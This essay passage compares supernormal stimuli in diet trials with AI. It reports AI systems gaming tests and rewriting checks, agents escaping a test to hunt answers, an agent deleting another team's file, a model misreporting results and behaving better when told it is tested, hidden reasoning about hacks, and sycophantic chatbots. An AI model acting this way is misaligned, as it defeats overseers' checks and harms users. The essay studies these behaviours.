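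Even the direction of the effect depends on whether intake is measured in calories or by weight. Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025), in *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, reanalysed the meals, excluding drinks and snacks. By weight, people ate 57 per cent more on the unprocessed diet, and all twenty showed this tendency. They took large helpings of fruit and vegetables, which have few calories per gram. If the response is defined as the weight of food eaten, the unprocessed diet drew the stronger response.

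Brunstrom and colleagues also examined a cue that researchers can define without looking at sales. Earlier experiments had found that people value foods with a roughly equal mix of energy from fat and carbohydrate, such as croissants, more than foods with the same calories mostly from one of them, such as cheese or pretzels. If *x* is carbohydrate's share of the energy from the two, the blend index is

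1 − |2*x* − 1|,

which is 0 when all the energy comes from one source and 1 when the split is equal. The ultra-processed items that people ate at lunch averaged 0.65, against 0.43 for the unprocessed ones. But people combined fatty and starchy items on their plates, so whole lunches scored 0.82 and 0.74. Ordinary cooking gets most of the way to the processed blend. The reanalysis found that meals with a more equal blend tended to contain more calories, but it did not vary the blend experimentally.

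Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) tested eating speed more directly in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*. They gave 41 adults two ultra-processed diets for two weeks each, one with textures that people eat slowly and the other with textures that people eat quickly. The diets were matched for liking, portion size and calories per gram. Participants ate 369 fewer kilocalories a day on the slow diet. The match was imperfect, since fat supplied 22 per cent of the energy in the slow diet and 33 per cent in the fast one. Still, the result suggests that texture can produce much of the effect Hall and colleagues found without making food more attractive. People may simply eat more soft food before they feel full, which is a different mechanism from a gull preferring a bigger egg.

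People don't always take in energy faster from more processed foods, either. When Forde, Mars and de Graaf pooled measurements of 327 foods, people on average took in energy about twice as fast from ultra-processed foods as from unprocessed ones. But the unprocessed foods ranged from 2 kilocalories a minute for iceberg lettuce to more than 230 for whole milk and fresh orange juice.

Hall's two diets also differed from each other more than most people's diets do. Ultra-processed food supplied 81 per cent of the energy in one and none in the other, and *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake* calls this comparison a proof of principle rather than a test of what any population eats. The UPDATE trial, reported by Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025) in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, came closer to ordinary life.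 The researchers delivered food to 55 adults in England who were overweight or obese. Each was to spend eight weeks on an ultra-processed diet and eight on a minimally processed one, in random order with a four-week break between them. Both diets followed the British government's healthy-eating guide.

Participants lost 2.06 per cent of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05 per cent on the ultra-processed one. The difference of about one percentage point had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.14 to 1.87. These people normally got two-thirds of their energy from ultra-processed food, and they still lost weight on a diet high in it when that diet met the guidelines. Processing seems to affect weight, but it doesn't make weight gain inevitable.

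UPDATE does not isolate an exaggerated cue any better than the ward trial did. The ultra-processed diet had more calories per gram, and participants rated its flavour and convenience higher. It also came in branded packaging, often with health claims. The better flavour is consistent with Barrett's account, but the trial can't separate its effect from those of the other differences. Dicken and colleagues also relied on participants' own reports of what they ate.

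### Whether people can climb off the egg

Barrett wants people to recognise supernormal stimuli and use their large brains to override the instinct. Humans, she writes in Rorotoko, are the one animal that can notice the plaster egg "and climb off". She regards willpower as a trainable skill and thinks people can learn to enjoy tart berries as much as cake. But she also proposes taxing or even banning junk food, and Harvard Gazette's *Playing on our instincts* (2010) reports that she wants government regulation where public health is at risk. These proposals suggest that recognising a supernormal stimulus is not always enough to resist it.

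Unlike Tinbergen's birds, people can learn from a label or a doctor that a food is bad for them and act on it, though it is less clear how far that ability goes. In an essay on Read the Sequences, a site that collects his writing, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that evolution gave humans only a limited power to resist temptation, because an animal that regularly passes up food will die. According to the Harvard Gazette, the animals also have an advantage over people, since a bird that escapes from the laboratory returns to natural stimuli, while people live among artificial ones.

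The trials suggest that the pull of ultra-processed food can be hard to notice. Hall's participants ate about 417 kilocalories a day more than they burned on the ultra-processed diet and lost weight on the other. Yet they reported no significant difference in hunger or fullness between the diets, after adjustment for how much they ate. The trial did not test willpower, because the participants weren't trying to resist and the researchers kept their daily weight from them. To correct for the overeating, they would need outside information, such as their weight.

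In UPDATE, ten people dropped out while on the minimally processed diet and none while on the ultra-processed one, even though the food was free. Those who provided data reported better control over their cravings on both diets, but their control improved about twice as much on the minimally processed one. The researchers had not told them which diet was which, so recognising a supernormal stimulus is unlikely to explain the difference. Changing the food on offer seems to have made self-control easier, which supports Barrett's case for regulation more than her image of the bird.

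Some of the restraint people show may not be deliberate. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?*, another analysis of the meals from Hall's trial, found that people are sensitive to the calories in energy-rich meals. Hall's participants also ate about 25 kilocalories less with each additional day on the ultra-processed diet, although nobody had asked them to cut down.

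## The comparison applied to AI: reward hacking and content optimised for people

In the food trials, people were in the position of Tinbergen's bird, and food manufacturers made the artificial egg. Writers on AI assign these roles in three ways. Some treat a reward model as the bird and the AI system being trained as the maker of the eggs. Others treat the trained system as the bird and training as the evolution that shaped its tastes. Others keep people as the bird and treat an AI system as the maker of the egg. An objection to one comparison often doesn't apply to the other two.

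### A reward model as the bird

People cannot judge every answer a chatbot produces during training, so developers collect a limited number of human comparisons, train a reward model on them, and adjust the chatbot to score well with it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effects of taking this adjustment too far.

Human judgements were too expensive for the purpose, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of these pairs to train smaller reward models as proxies, then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model stays the same and generates *n* answers, and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, the language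 model changes step by step towards answers that the proxy scores highly.

With both methods the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. To measure the amount of optimisation, the researchers used *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a statistical measure of how far the answers have moved from the model's original ones. The gold score, starting from zero, followed

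*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

Here α reflects how much optimisation helps at first and β how quickly the benefit wears off. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality would peak when the answer with the highest proxy score was picked from about 150, and would return to its starting level at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

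Best-of-*n* closely resembles offering a bird many eggs and keeping the one it likes best. The language model could have written any of the answers anyway, and the selection finds the rare ones that the proxy overrates. Regressional failure from ordinary noise would only slow the gold score's rise. The score's decline therefore suggests something like the extremal failure that the giant egg illustrates, although a different kind of noise could also cause it.

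Proxies trained on more comparisons held up better. A larger language model did not exploit its proxy more, since the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) as for one with 1.2 billion. This is reassuring, but the experiment compared only two sizes of a 2022 model. The gold standard was also a reward model, so the experiment shows that one model's scores diverged from another's, and we can only infer that they would diverge from people's.

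Reward hacking has since spread well beyond overrated answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, April 2026) sorts it into four levels. At the lowest, a system amplifies surface features that raters tend to like, such as length, politeness or agreement with the user. At the second, it produces something the evaluator can't tell from good work, such as a made-up chain of reasoning that ends in the right answer. At the third, it exploits the biases of whatever is judging it. At the highest, it interferes with the test itself, for instance by rewriting the checks that its code has to pass.

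Only the lowest level looks much like a supernormal stimulus. A made-up proof that earns the same score as a valid one is closer to mimicry. Rewriting the test has no counterpart in Tinbergen's work, because a dummy egg could not alter the bird's eyesight. In an extreme case from July 2026, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for the answers.

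Wang and colleagues explain all four levels by compression. A reward reduces the many dimensions of human aims to one, so very different answers can earn the same score, and hard optimisation finds the ones that take the least effort. Optimisation also pushes the system towards kinds of answer that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the evaluator's scores are least reliable. This explanation is plausible, but it explains failures more easily than it predicts them, because every reward compresses something and yet systems trained on such rewards now differ enormously in how often they cheat.

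Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a test in which the AI safety firm Gray Swan ran leading models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the tasks 0.8 per cent of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

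Even a low rate of cheating can include cases that are hard to recognise. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a tentative study done in a couple of days, automatic graders flagged cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The researcher, peralice, at first mistook some of these cases for grading errors, but on a closer look found that the model had misreported the numbers its own code used.

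Google has reported a case in which training made cheating harder to see. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning too. The run was small and did not feed into any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's full safety report. Hacking-related words became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent over the run. In a comparable run without the accidental penalty, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

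The penalty made open discussion a less reliable sign of cheating, much as the bounty in Hanoi made a rat's tail less reliable evidence of a dead rat. This is a clear case of proxy failure, but it does not involve a supernormal stimulus, because the training suppressed a signal instead of exaggerating one.

The analogy also fails to capture how the stimulus is produced. Tinbergen's birds met a few fixed dummy eggs, whereas reinforcement learning tries huge numbers of outputs and builds each round on what scored well in the last. Developers can also retrain a reward model on the very answers it overrated, while a population of birds would need generations to adapt. Retraining does not always solve the problem, since Wang and colleagues warn that the evaluator and the system can adapt to each other and end up sharing blind spots. Cuckoos and their hosts, which also adapt to each other, are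 a better model for this than a bird and a dummy egg.

### The trained system as the bird

Eliezer Yudkowsky used supernormal stimuli in a different argument, about what a trained mind ends up wanting. In *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007), he wrote that the taste of a candy bar "wasn't in the training dataset" of human evolution. Later that year, in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, he took from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides the idea that organisms carry out old adaptations rather than pursue reproductive success as such. His example is the appetite for sugar and fat, which people follow even when it leaves them with fewer children.

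Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on this idea. The economist Robin Hanson paraphrases their argument in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). Someone who knew only how humans evolved could not easily have predicted that they would like ice cream, sex with contraception or the artificial sweetener sucralose. By the same reasoning, an AI system's makers can learn little from its training about what it will want once it is far more powerful. The book's online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, adds that the system would probably pursue something that looks pointless to people, with human extinction as a side effect.

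The argument depends on a change in what the system can do, because many different drives would produce the same good behaviour in training and lead to different behaviour only when new options appear. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that a taste for sweet and fatty food led people to eat healthily until they could invent Oreos and Doritos. In this example, people created the stimuli they respond to. Tinbergen's oystercatcher never made itself a larger egg, so his experiments can't support this part of the argument, which rests on human history.

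Yudkowsky's claim that ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment is questionable. Foragers could get honey and animal fat, and an equal mixture of the two would have more than twice the sugar and fat of ice cream. With a little more fat, it would also have more salt. Defenders of his argument can reply that if people prefer ice cream to honeyed fat, their tastes are even harder to predict from their origins than he supposed. But this reply abandons the idea that ice cream simply pushes a cue beyond its natural range.

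In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner disputes a related assumption, that a very capable trained system will pursue reward itself. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without finishing its task over finishing the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, such an agent would choose the reward over the pizza. Turner argues that reward changes the system's internal workings, making whatever led to the reward more likely in future, rather than acting as a goal that the system sees and then seeks. The system may come to want pizza, or something else entirely.

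This objection weakens Yudkowsky's 2007 argument less than it might seem to, because both men hold that a mind need not want the thing that shaped it. Turner's essay counts against the idea of an AI system that wants a high score as an end in itself, but his account allows for a system that has learned to want some odd substitute for its task.

Critics reply that Turner's claim covers only a narrow class of training methods, and that reward hacking by current language models shows they do pursue reward. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to methods that reinforce successful actions directly, without planning through a model of the world. These still include an important case, the algorithm Gao and colleagues used. Reward hacking doesn't settle whether models pursue reward, because a system might cheat either to get reward or out of habit, after cheating earned reward in training.

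One way to distinguish a blind habit of cheating from a desire for reward is to test whether cheating depends on what the system believes about its evaluator. In a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, peralice found that Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate only fell from 57 to 53 per cent. Such a line should not affect a blind habit. However, a system that had learned to behave well in anything labelled a test would also cheat less, without wanting reward, and the result comes from one line in one task.

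Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, criticised the evolutionary comparison in 2022 and again in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He argues that evolution could not make human ancestors care directly about genetic fitness because they had no concept of it, whereas AI systems encounter human values throughout their training. He also argues that AI training is better compared to what a person learns in a lifetime. People come to like ice cream because they eat it and find it rewarding, which is how training ordinarily works. On this view, developers should simply avoid rewarding behaviour they don't want. *Two notions of a goal* supports his choice of comparison, noting that people are born with very few specific goals, such as suckling, and learn the rest from feedback.

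One reader asked Pope whether he was proposing to use the true reward function. He replied that he was not proposing anything, only denying that ice cream illustrates a failure relevant to AI. But the question points to a gap in his argument, because developers cannot always recognise bad behaviour and withhold the reward. If they could, Gao's gold scores would not have fallen. Lifetime learning also depends on what a person finds rewarding, and evolution did set that.

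Others compare training with animal breeding, since breeders choose what they want and keep checking what they get. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested that humans carefully bred to be friendly and open to correction would quite likely be friendly within the range of current human behaviour, but that the process might break down far beyond it. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* develops the same comparison in response to the 2025 book. Breeding fits developers' control over training better than natural selection does, but the problem of proxies remains because breeders select on traits they can see. For example, dogs bred for flat faces often struggle to breathe.

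The dispute depends on how predictably a trained system behaves outside its training, which can't be settled by an analogy with taste buds. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about this dispute, one speaker asks why anyone would declare alignment intractable by reasoning from evolution, without studying how machine learning works. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a similar complaint about the 2025 book's reliance on parables. Researchers have begun to replace this guesswork with measurement. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces a method for calculating which training pressures make a given trait more common.

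Unlike evolution, developers can also create a supernormal stimulus before the system encounters it in use, test how the system responds and train against bad responses. This works only for stimuli that developers think of and can stage convincingly, and a system that recognises the test may behave better there than elsewhere.

### People as the bird

Yudkowsky's essay on superstimuli was mostly about markets. He argued that a company that makes its game 5 per cent more addictive might take half of a competitor's customers, so competition keeps making products more addictive even after they start to harm people. An AI system that learns from people's reactions could search for more addictive products faster and tailor them to each person.

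Neuroscientists have come closest to building such a stimulus in the laboratory. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used an artificial neural network model of the monkey visual system to design images that would excite chosen sites in V4, a middle stage of visual processing. The images, which looked like swirling textures, drove the sites on average roughly 40 per cent beyond the highest response to any of several hundred natural-looking images. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, used the responses of a living neuron to guide the design. A program generated images, recorded how strongly a monkey's neuron fired at each, and made new images from the most effective ones. Some of these images excited the neuron more than any natural photograph in the comparison.

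Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) extended this to people in *Human Brain Responses Are Modulated When Exposed to Optimized Natural Images or Synthetically Generated Images*. In brain scans, a region that responds to faces and another that responds to bodies reacted more strongly to the best synthetic images than to the best natural ones. Images designed for a particular person's brain also produced a stronger response in that person than images designed for someone else's.

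These experiments include the comparison with natural objects that the diet trials lacked, and Ponce's search with feedback is much like AI training. But they do not include behaviour. A gull chick pecks at the rod, whereas nobody showed that the monkeys preferred the textures or would give anything up to see them. A neuron's firing is one part of a response, so an image that maximises it may leave the animal indifferent.

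For chatbots, the evidence is about behaviour, and the exaggerated feature is agreement. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI (2025) explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but results from the standard evaluations and trials with a small number of users had looked good.

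Here the roles overlap, since people's ratings shaped the reward and the reward shaped the model that people then rated. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so we cannot tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed. The comparison with birds fails in this case because users noticed the flattery, mocked it in public and got the product changed within days, which is roughly the remedy Barrett hopes for.

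Milder flattery may not provoke such a reaction. Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got flattering answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

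That is the best evidence for AI-made superstimuli of the kind Barrett describes, because the same feature attracted people and made them less inclined to do something that would probably have helped them. But the experiments compared one chatbot with another, so they do not show that people prefer a flattering machine to a friend. They also measured harm only to people's intentions on the day of the experiment.

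The claim that AI companions outcompete human company, as the plaster egg outcompeted the real one, goes further than this evidence and still rests on the analogy. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. Heavier users ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to the heavier use.

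Researchers have measured the gap between what holds people's attention on social media and what they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm chose for users with the latest posts from the accounts they followed. The algorithm favoured angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side. Users did not prefer the political posts it picked, and those posts left them feeling worse about their political opponents. Clicks and replies were a poor proxy for what these users valued. The study doesn't show that the posts were supernormal, because the algorithm only selected from the ordinary posts already on the site.
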